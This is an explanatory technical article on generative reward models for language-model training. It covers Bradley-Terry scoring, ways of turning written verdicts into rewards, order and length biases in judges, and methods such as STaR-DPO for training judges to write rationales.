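# Generative reward models: judging by written reasoning, voting and extra inference compute

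## What a reward model does and the two ways to build one

A reward model scores or ranks answers. In work on large language models, it is nearly always a language model itself. Developers copy a language model, train the copy on examples of better and worse answers, and then use it to grade more text than any group of people could read. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, so RLHF trains a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer.

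A scalar reward model, the usual design, outputs a single number. A generative reward model outputs text, typically some reasoning (the rationale) followed by a verdict such as "Yes, the solution is correct" or "Answer A is better". Generating this text takes far more computation per judgment, and since 2024 researchers have been trying to find out what benefits, if any, the extra computation brings.

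### Two uses for a score

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler use. A language model generates N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the first, regardless of the size of its lead. The language model itself does not change. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. The user gets a correct answer only if the language model generates one and the reward model ranks it first.

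The other use is training. Practitioners call the model under training the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the usual objective as

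$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is a penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

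The penalty is there because the reward only approximates quality. If a reward model scores some kind of bad answer too highly, the damage is limited in best-of-N, where it can only pick among answers the unchanged model wrote. In training, the same error makes that kind of answer more common, so the next batch contains more of it and the reward goes up again.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

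Most training data for reward models consists of comparisons. Annotators look at a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. Many annotation interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training, leaving the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Comparisons are appealing partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer can be wrong too, and the pair still carries information about which answer is less bad.

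To get from comparisons to scores, reward modeling borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and lets the score $r_i$ be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

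$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose a reward model gives one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

Training then looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

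$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the annotator preferred the 1.2 answer, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator preferred the other one, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so a pair that the model already orders correctly and confidently has almost no effect on the weights.

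The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. This is harmless in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. In policy training it can make the reward signal noisy, and Mahan and colleagues note that earlier RLHF systems compensated by subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer.

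Giving each answer a single score also forces the answers into a single ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model must predict that A beats C about 88% of the time, because each 73% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1, the gaps add, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Real annotators may not follow this pattern, and Lambert lists non-transitive preferences among the places where theory and practice differ. A judge that reads both answers together and picks one doesn't have this constraint, though that doesn't guarantee better judgments.

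### The scalar head

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its last internal vector, the hidden state, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. A scalar reward model ends instead in a scalar head, a small linear layer that multiplies the hidden state at the answer's final token by one learned set of weights to produce one number. The head adds perhaps a few thousand weights to a model with billions, and Bradley-Terry training adjusts the head and the rest of the model together.

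Scoring an answer takes little compute because one forward pass, a single run of the network, covers the whole prompt and answer. Ranking 32 candidates therefore takes 32 passes. A model that writes its judgment must process the same text and then run another pass for each token it writes, and each pass must wait for the previous one to finish. Writing a 300-token critique of each of the 32 candidates adds 9,600 passes.

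According to *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the drawback is that the model has to do any reasoning about the answer implicitly, inside that single pass. The part of the network that produces language is unused.

### Preference and correctness

Some reward models judge which response people would like more, such as the better of two short poems about a goldfish. Others, called verifiers, judge whether a response is correct, such as a solution to an algebra problem, which is right or wrong regardless of what annotators think. Much of the evidence on generative judging comes from verifiers.

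A verifier can be trained on individually labeled solutions instead of pairs. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe. A fixed model writes many solutions to each problem, and each solution is labeled correct or incorrect. A classifier then learns to output a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with loss $-\log r$ on correct solutions and $-\log(1-r)$ on incorrect ones. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, $r$ has an absolute meaning because it estimates the probability that the solution is correct. (A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert observes, though the literature uses the names loosely.) A learned verifier is useful for best-of-N on new problems, where the correct answer is unknown. When the answer is known, a simple program can check the final result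 instead.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what a written check can add. The problem asks how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The bundle costs $16, so he pays $26 and saves $34. The solution under review overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and arrives at $42. It reads well, and a scalar verifier gave it 0.999. A verifier trained to write out its checking recomputed the bundle, flagged the step and answered "No"; its average score over many such attempts was 0.0015. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism works.

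It also suggests why results may not carry over from one kind of reward model to the other. A model can recompute a sum by writing out the steps, but it is less obvious what steps it would write out to decide which of two condolence letters has the better tone.

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built RewardBench, the most common benchmark for reward models, because earlier test sets had two problems. They came from the same annotation efforts as the training data, and annotators disagreed so often that accuracy topped out between 60% and 70%. Each RewardBench example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the chosen answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in the rejected code. A reward model gets an example right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The four main sections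 hold 358 examples of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning (mathematics and code). Some of the harder chat examples come from a collection of answers designed to fool language models used as judges.

Scores rose quickly, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the pairs with groups of four answers in *RewardBench 2*. In most sections one answer is right and three are wrong, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The team tested generative judges with two prompts, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a rating of each answer alone, and reported the better result for each model, a small advantage that scalar models do not get.

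A test is in distribution when its examples come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution when they come from somewhere else. Mahan and colleagues, for instance, trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about following general instructions. They used a held-out part of UltraFeedback as their in-distribution test and RewardBench as their out-of-distribution test. RewardBench would be closer to in distribution for a reward model trained on data more like it.

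During policy training, a reward model routinely scores unfamiliar answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^H$ possible answers of length $H$, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. As the policy changes, its answers drift away from the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

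### From prompted judges to trained ones

The practice of asking a language model for a written opinion came from outside reward modeling. In the method known as LLM-as-a-judge, a developer prompts an off-the-shelf model to compare answers, without training it for the task. In a typical prompt, written for the chat assistant test MT-Bench, the model is told to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and not to favor an answer for its length or position. Verdicts can also be pointwise, meaning that they rate one answer alone. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, contrasts a pointwise score of 3 out of 5 with a comparative verdict that response 1 beats response 2.

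Prompted judges used two techniques already common in other uses of language models. The first is chain-of-thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The second is spending more test-time compute (or inference compute), which is computation used when the model is in use rather than in training. A judge can do this by writing at greater length or by voting, which means judging the same case several times and combining the verdicts. A scalar head offers neither option, since it outputs only a number, and the same input always gives the same number. But the prompted judges of the time were mostly worse than trained scalar models at picking the better answer, so the obvious next step was to train a judge that still wrote out its reasoning.

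Three groups took that step in 2024. In August, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, were working on best-of-N selection in mathematics and trained verifiers to answer "Yes" or "No", with or without a rationale first. Ankner and colleagues, at Databricks and several universities, published the same month but kept the scalar head from the older design. Their model writes a critique, and the head, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, then reads the prompt, the answer and the critique and outputs a number. In October, Mahan and colleagues, at SynthLabs and Stanford, dropped the head and trained a judge to name the better of two answers. They argued that scalar models were unreliable away from their training data and that untrained judges often disagreed with users' preferences.

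Research on generative reward models continues. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) compares seven versions of a judge, each of which writes a critique and then chooses A or B. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still reports that generative reward models tend to trail the existing kind on reward-model benchmarks, although all three founding papers report beating scalar models in at least some settings.

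Part of that disagreement comes from comparing models that differ in size, training data and much else. When these are held equal, is a written judgment more accurate than a number read off the same model? How much do more samples or longer reasoning improve its accuracy? And would the same computation help more if it were used elsewhere, for example to generate more answers to choose from?

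## How a written judgment becomes a reward

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both need a number for each answer, but a generative reward model outputs text. Developers use several rules to convert the text into a number, and the choice of rule can change which answer scores higher, even with the same judge.

Mahan and colleagues give a small example of such a judge's task. A user writes, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Two judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared the answers using the same prompt. The untrained judge went through the six criteria in the prompt (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), favored B on four of them because its list was longer, and chose B. The other judge, which had been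 trained on preference data, also began by criticizing A for lacking depth, but then noted that the user wanted two species and B names three, and chose A.

### The probability of "Yes"

In the simplest format the judge reads one answer and outputs one word. Zhang and colleagues take a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ and append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ in the formulas. A function called softmax turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens, known as logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The reward is the probability of "Yes":

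$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

A "Yes" or "No" alone would be a poor reward. If 20 of 32 candidate solutions get a "Yes", best-of-N can't choose among those 20. Using the probability of "Yes" as the reward lets it rank a solution with 0.97 above one with 0.81.

An answer-only judge of this kind is very close to a scalar head. Suppose nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No". Then

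$$r(x,y) \approx \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}),$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. Each logit is the hidden state multiplied by that token's learned weights, so the difference between the two is also a linear function of the hidden state, just like the output of a scalar verifier. The weights for "Yes" and "No" come from the language model's original training, though, while a new scalar head usually starts from random values. And because the judge still learns by predicting the next token, developers can train it on writing correct solutions at the same time. If an answer-only judge beats a scalar head, extra computation at inference can't be the reason, since both make a single pass.

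The question "Is the answer correct?" works better for algebra than for the ocean question. "Yes" is defensible for B because every animal it lists lives in the ocean, but "No" is also defensible because B ignores the request for two. A very strict judge could even mark A wrong, since "shark" covers hundreds of species. A judge that sees only one answer needs its own standard for how strict to be.

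The reasoning version first samples a rationale $v$ after the instruction "Let's verify step by step" ($I_{\text{CoT}}$), then reads off the same probability with the rationale in view:

$$v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}), \qquad r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I).$$

Sampling makes the reward random. A second run on the same solution produces a different rationale and possibly a different verdict, so Zhang and colleagues normally average the score over 32 rationales. In one of their examples, a solution simplifies $-1 + \tfrac{3(x-8)}{2}$ to $\tfrac{3}{2}x - \tfrac{23}{2}$, when the constant should be $-13$. A scalar verifier gave this wrong solution 0.827. The rationale printed in the paper recomputes the step, gets $-13$ and ends in "No", but the average score was 0.438, so many of the other rationales evidently leaned toward "Yes".

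### Naming the better answer

A pairwise judge reads both answers and outputs a token that names one of them. Softmax over the two possible tokens gives a preference probability:

$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had an off-the-shelf Google model label preference data, using the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". These probabilities distinguish a 60–40 preference from a 99–1 preference, whereas searching the model's prose for a sentence like "The first response is better" would lose that difference. To include a rationale, they ran the model twice. The first prompt asked for an explanation of which answer was better. A program then added the explanation to the original prompt, ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=", and read the probabilities of "1" and "2".

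Mahan and colleagues train both an answer-only judge, which outputs a bare letter, and a reasoning judge, which writes an explanation followed by the letter in double square brackets so that a program can find it easily. Seeing the two ocean answers side by side lets the judge compare the number of names, two against three, as well as the lengths of the answers. The untrained judge focuses on the difference in length in its rationale.

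After a judge writes a rationale, its verdict probability is often close to 0 or 1, because the text has already explained which answer is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this effect on untrained judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. When GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. So with a reasoning judge, the probability may add little to the verdict itself. Any uncertainty appears mostly as disagreement between separately sampled rationales.

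### Written scores

A judge can also grade an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ask for an integer from 0 to 9, a range in which every score is a single digit. A program can use the digit with the highest probability, or it can compute the expected score

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of digit $k$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1.

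Suppose a judge grades the ocean answers separately. For A it puts probability 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. For B the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so they tie on that measure, but A has the higher expected score, 7.1 against 6.7. Liu and colleagues use the expected score in policy training because it separates answers more finely. Lee and colleagues had earlier used a similar method with grades from 1 to 10. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1 and used it directly as the reward, without training a separate reward model.

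Wang and colleagues compared the two rules on three general-purpose models and on Prometheus 2, a model specialized for evaluating other models. Weighting the options by probability was more accurate than taking the most probable one in 92 of 120 cases, which included pairwise formats. With grades from 1 to 9, most of the gain came from breaking ties. Without a rationale, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable grade was the same for both answers on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was higher for the better answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct in this test, so breaking ties this well accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points by which overall accuracy rose, from 72.2% to 79.3%. A finer scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most probable grades tied on 20% of pairs with grades from 1 to 99, compared with 17% with grades from 1 to 9.

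In the same experiments, rationales generally made grading worse. With the expected score, Llama's accuracy was 72.7% when it wrote a rationale and 79.3% when it didn't, and across all the grading formats the answer-only version did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rationale following one line of argument, which removes the spread of probabilities that the expected score depends on. They trained no judges, and they used one prompt wording per format and one rationale per case, so the result doesn't extend to averages over many rationales. When the task was to choose between two answers, a rationale raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, while GPT-4o did slightly better without one (90.5% against 88.6%). Lee and colleagues, who also had their judge choose between two answers, found that asking for reasoning consistently improved agreement with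 human annotators.

A pairwise judge can write grades too. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges to read two answers and then write a grade for each, a verdict on which is better, or both. The three versions performed about equally well. Their pairwise judge gave good and bad answers grades that were further apart than those from a judge that read one answer at a time, probably because it could compare the two answers directly.

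### A critique with a scalar head

The Critique-out-Loud design of Ankner and colleagues gets its number from a scalar head but lets the model write first:

$$c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad r(x,y,c) = w \cdot h(x,y,c).$$

Here $c$ is the critique, $h$ is the hidden state after the model has processed the prompt, the answer and the critique, and $w$ contains the head's weights. The critique of answer B might be that the animals are right but the user asked for two, and the head might output −0.4. If the head output 0.9 after A's critique, the Bradley-Terry model would convert the gap of 1.3 into a 79% chance that people prefer A.

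This keeps most of the convenience of scalar models. Ranking 32 candidates takes 32 critiques, and exact ties are very unlikely. The score also doesn't depend on the probability of a verdict word, which can get stuck near 0 or 1. On RewardBench, Ankner and colleagues report accuracy 4.65 percentage points higher than a classic scalar model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. They also argue that a classic model learns the average preference of many people, while a model that writes a critique can reason about several preferences before its head produces a score.

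*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the design to models that handle images as well as text. Training the critique-writing part on annotators' brief comments didn't improve performance much, so the team expanded the comments into fuller explanations and trained on those.

A disadvantage is that the score never appears in the text. Someone reading a harsh critique can't check that it led to a low score, because the head can weigh the critique in whatever way it learned during training. Mahan and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the hybrid needs a special architecture and that Ankner and colleagues relied on a separate strong model to supply critiques for training. A judge that outputs a letter needs only an ordinary language model.

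### Comparisons without scores

Yes/No probabilities, grades of single answers and the hybrid's output all attach a number to each answer. A pairwise judge doesn't have to behave as if such numbers existed. Write $\ell(y_1, y_2)$ for the log-odds that the judge gives to the first answer over the second, meaning $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its preference probability. If every answer had one Bradley-Terry score, $\ell(y_1,y_2)$ would equal $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, and two rules would follow:

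$$\ell(y_1,y_3) = \ell(y_1,y_2) + \ell(y_2,y_3), \qquad \ell(y_1,y_2) = -\ell(y_2,y_1).$$

A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, and only the differences between scores matter. For four answers it therefore has three numbers to set, while a pairwise judge has twelve, one for each ordered pair. Mahan and colleagues present this added flexibility as the main contribution of their method, which they describe as strictly more general than Bradley-Terry reward modeling.

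Breaking the first rule makes cycles possible. Suppose the ocean question also has an answer C, a 200-word essay about dolphins and sharks. A judge might prefer A to B because B names too many animals, B to C because C is too long, and C to A because C names exactly two animals and gives some information about them. Each choice has a reason, and people's preferences can also form cycles, so a judge that reproduces a cycle may reflect real preferences. But then best-of-N has no best answer to find, and if it runs the comparisons as a knockout tournament, the winner depends on how the answers are paired.

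Breaking the second rule is harder to excuse, because an answer's position in the prompt has nothing to do with its quality.

### Order bias

A judge has order bias (or position bias) if swapping the answers changes its preference by more than relabeling them would. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

$$\hat{P}(y_0, y_1) \neq 1 - \hat{P}(y_1, y_0),$$

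where $\hat{P}$ is the judge's probability for whichever answer comes first.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can strongly affect its verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues ran an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, and it chose the better answer 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on only 32.3% of pairs. On another benchmark, PPE Correctness, the same model's accuracy was similar in the two orders, at 54.7% and 54.1%, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 44% of pairs. If the better answer comes first about half the time, a bias toward one position helps about as often as it hurts, so it barely shows in the average accuracy. Lee and colleagues found the problem especially common in smaller judges.

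The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average:

$$\bar{P}(y_0,y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\hat{P}(y_0,y_1) + 1 - \hat{P}(y_1,y_0)\big].$$

The average always obeys the swap rule, but it takes twice the compute. Averaging before picking a winner matters a lot. Suppose a judge gives ocean answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Picking a winner each time gives each answer one win, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65, so A wins. Wang and colleagues tested both procedures on Llama-3.1-8B with a rationale, with "equal" as a third possible verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they picked winners first and 73.1% when they averaged first. The two procedures can only differ where the orders disagree, so even inconsistent judgments contained useful information about which preference was stronger.

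Swapping the answers doesn't correct a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The 2023 paper on verbosity bias warns that training on such preferences can make a policy's answers excessively long. The untrained judge's choice of B looks like this bias, even though its prompt told it not to let length influence the evaluation. However, Mahan and colleagues print the comparison only with B second, so the verdict alone doesn't rule out a preference for the second position, although the rationale repeatedly mentions B's greater detail.

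Another remedy is to judge each answer alone, which removes order bias. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge from Whitehouse and colleagues graded the better answer higher on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. Their most consistent pairwise judge of that size, which they had rewarded in training for being right in both orders, picked the better answer in both orders on 43.9% of pairs and flipped its choice when the order changed on 28.7%. Much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for a flip. If a flip or a tie counts as half a point, the value of a coin toss, the pairwise judge gets 58.3% and the pointwise judge 58.5%. The pointwise judge is more consistent, but on this evidence it isn't much better at telling good answers from bad.

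### From verdicts to training rewards

To train a policy with a pairwise judge, developers need to turn comparisons back into a number for each answer. One way is to compare everything the policy writes with a fixed reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, such as a human-written reply or one sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the probability that the new answer $y$ beats the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p = \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. It follows that $\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{d}$, and taking logarithms gives the identity that Mahan and colleagues use:

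$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{1 - p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}.$$

The left side is the reward earlier RLHF systems computed by subtracting a reference answer's score. The right side depends only on a preference probability, which a pairwise judge can supply. A probability of 0.73 becomes a reward of about 1, and 0.5 becomes 0.

Suppose the reference is "Dolphin and shark" and the policy writes the three-animal answer. If the judge gives that answer a probability of 0.8, the reward is 1.39 and training makes longer lists more likely, whereas a probability of 0.2 gives a reward of −1.39 and makes them less likely.

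The conversion has two weak points. Log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a probability of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.6 and a probability of 0.9999 gives 9.2. A rationale often pushes the verdict probability to such extremes, so rewards could vary widely over differences that mean very little, and in practice they would need a cap. The identity also assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores, which may not be true of a pairwise judge. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then using C as the reference gives B a positive reward and A a negative one, even though the judge prefers A to B.

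The alternative uses no reference. Liu and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. With a pairwise judge, the reward of answer $y_i$ is its win rate against the rest of the group:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j],$$

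where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the ocean question: one with two sea animals, one with three, one with a single sea animal and one with two land animals. If the judge ranks them in that order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

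Win rates are bounded, so an overconfident judge can't produce enormous rewards, but narrow wins count as much as decisive ones. If a group consists of three answers that beat each other in a cycle, all three have the same win rate and the policy learns nothing from them. The average win rate also stays at one half however good the answers become, provided the judge picks the same winner in either order. (The paper gives the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.) Liu and colleagues therefore had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o, to see whether the policy was improving.

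The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A group of 8 answers contains 28 pairs and a group of 16 contains 120, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Comparing each answer with a reference instead takes only 8 or 16 judgments, or twice that in both orders. When every judgment includes a rationale of several hundred tokens, the judge can easily use more compute than the policy being trained.

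## Training a judge to reason

A preference dataset records which answer won but not why. For the ocean question, it would contain the prompt, the two answers and the letter A, but no explanation mentioning that the user asked for two animals. That is enough to train a scalar head or an answer-only judge, since both only predict the label. A reasoning judge has to write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before giving the label, and the dataset has no examples of it.

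People could write the missing rationales, but Zhang and colleagues expect this to become more expensive and difficult as language models surpass humans at reasoning. So developers have language models write them. The methods differ mainly in how much information the model is given about the right answer, and in what developers do with rationales that lead to the wrong verdict.

### Rationales written with a solution in view

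A simple way to collect training rationales in mathematics is to prompt a model with "Let's verify step by step" and keep only the rationales whose verdict matches the known label. Zhang and colleagues report that these rationales are often poor, because a model can reach the right verdict half the time by guessing "Yes" or "No".

The filter is much weaker for training judges than for training problem solvers, because a judge can often guess the right verdict. Suppose a model properly checks 40 solutions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 70 verdicts right, and the filter keeps all 70 rationales, including about 30 with a worthless check. When a model has to solve problems, its answer is a number such as 34, which a guess almost never matches, so nearly everything the filter keeps is sound.

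To fix this, the team shows the writer a reference solution, which can be any model-written solution with the correct final answer. For a problem like Tim's cable bill, the writer would see one solution in which the bundle costs $16 and another in which it costs $8, and would only have to find where they diverge. The team still filters by verdict afterwards. The verifier being trained sees only the problem and the solution under review, because it will have no reference solution in use.

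Training is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the verifier learns to predict the rationale $v$ and the verdict one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(v \mid x, y) - \log p(\text{verdict} \mid x, y, v).$$

By default, the team also trains the judge to write correct solutions by adding a weighted loss of the same kind, on the theory that solving and checking are related skills.

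The resulting verifiers were built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained on rationales that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote, yet they picked better solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro did as a prompted judge. A likely reason is that the reference solutions made those rationales better than Gemini's usual judgments.

Mahan and colleagues point out that this method needs full reference solutions during training. These are easy to get in school mathematics, where a program can sample solutions until one has the right final answer. A program can't do this for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, which have no single right answer to check against.

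### The judge's own rationales

Mahan and colleagues started from preference pairs alone and adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict for every training pair. A program discards the judgments whose verdict disagrees with the dataset's label, and the judge trains on the rest with the same supervised loss. The retrained judge then writes new rationales, and the cycle repeats.

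On UltraFeedback this achieved nothing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 67.4% after training and 67.75% before it. (These scores, like the others from this paper, combine 32 sampled judgments by majority vote.)

This is because the surviving rationales are text the judge already tended to write, mostly about pairs it already tended to get right. A pair the judge gets right nine times in ten is nine times as likely to supply a training example as a pair it gets right once in ten, and a pair it always gets wrong supplies none. The coin-toss problem also recurs. On the ocean question, the filter keeps a rationale that prefers A because the user asked for two animals, but it would also keep one that prefers A because dolphins are popular.

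A variant called STaR-DPO also uses the judgments that STaR discards. For a given pair, let $j_w$ be a judgment (rationale and verdict together) that reached the right verdict and $j_l$ one that reached the wrong verdict. The judge trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(j_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(j_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j_l)}\right).$$

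Here $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two judgments instead of two answers. A judgment's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Two judgments of the same pair usually share much of their text, since both restate the question and describe the answers. The shared parts affect both scores in roughly the same way, so their effects largely cancel and the training signal comes mostly from the parts that differ.

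STaR-DPO reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench, where the untrained judge scored 75% or 78% (the paper gives both figures). The team also trained a judge on UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset rose from 68.8% to 90.2%. The improvement carried over to RewardBench's reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 76.6% to 87.2%, but not to the chat and safety sections, where it fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

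Huang, He and colleagues (2026) give more evidence in *Think-J* that the wrong judgments matter. They first train a judge on 707 carefully chosen pairs, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On the same pairs they train a second model, the critic, which receives a verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. For each new pair, the critic writes reasoning for the opposite verdict to the judge's, so every pair yields one good and one bad judgment for DPO. They also build a version with reinforcement learning and report whichever does better.

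With training pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the Llama-3-8B judge scored 84.1% on RewardBench, compared with 74.8% for supervised training on the good judgments alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the scores were 85.3% and 79.8%. Training on only the 707 starting examples gave 76.5% for Llama and 80.0% for Qwen, so adding thousands of good judgments without bad ones for contrast did not raise either model's score.

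### A writer that already knows the verdict

For cases the model always gets wrong, the original STaR method gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. Mahan and colleagues tried this as a separate training method. They gave a rationalization model each pair of answers, told it which one was preferred, and had it write a justification. They then trained the judge to reproduce these justifications with supervised learning.

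This judge matched STaR-DPO on held-out data from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, but on RewardBench it scored below the untrained judge, whichever of the two datasets it had trained on. Tests only on data similar to the training set would therefore have missed that STaR-DPO improved the judge in general while this recipe made it worse.

Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were off-policy, meaning unlike what the judge would have written itself. The judge can imitate them on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it writes something different from its training examples, and its verdict then depends on text it never learned to draw conclusions from. They say this hypothesis needs further study.

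Another possible explanation is that a writer told that A won can settle for any argument in A's favor. The writers in the mathematics recipe also had help, but they had a reference solution, which shows where the mistake is and not just which side to argue for. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the training text came from a different writer that had also been given the verdict.

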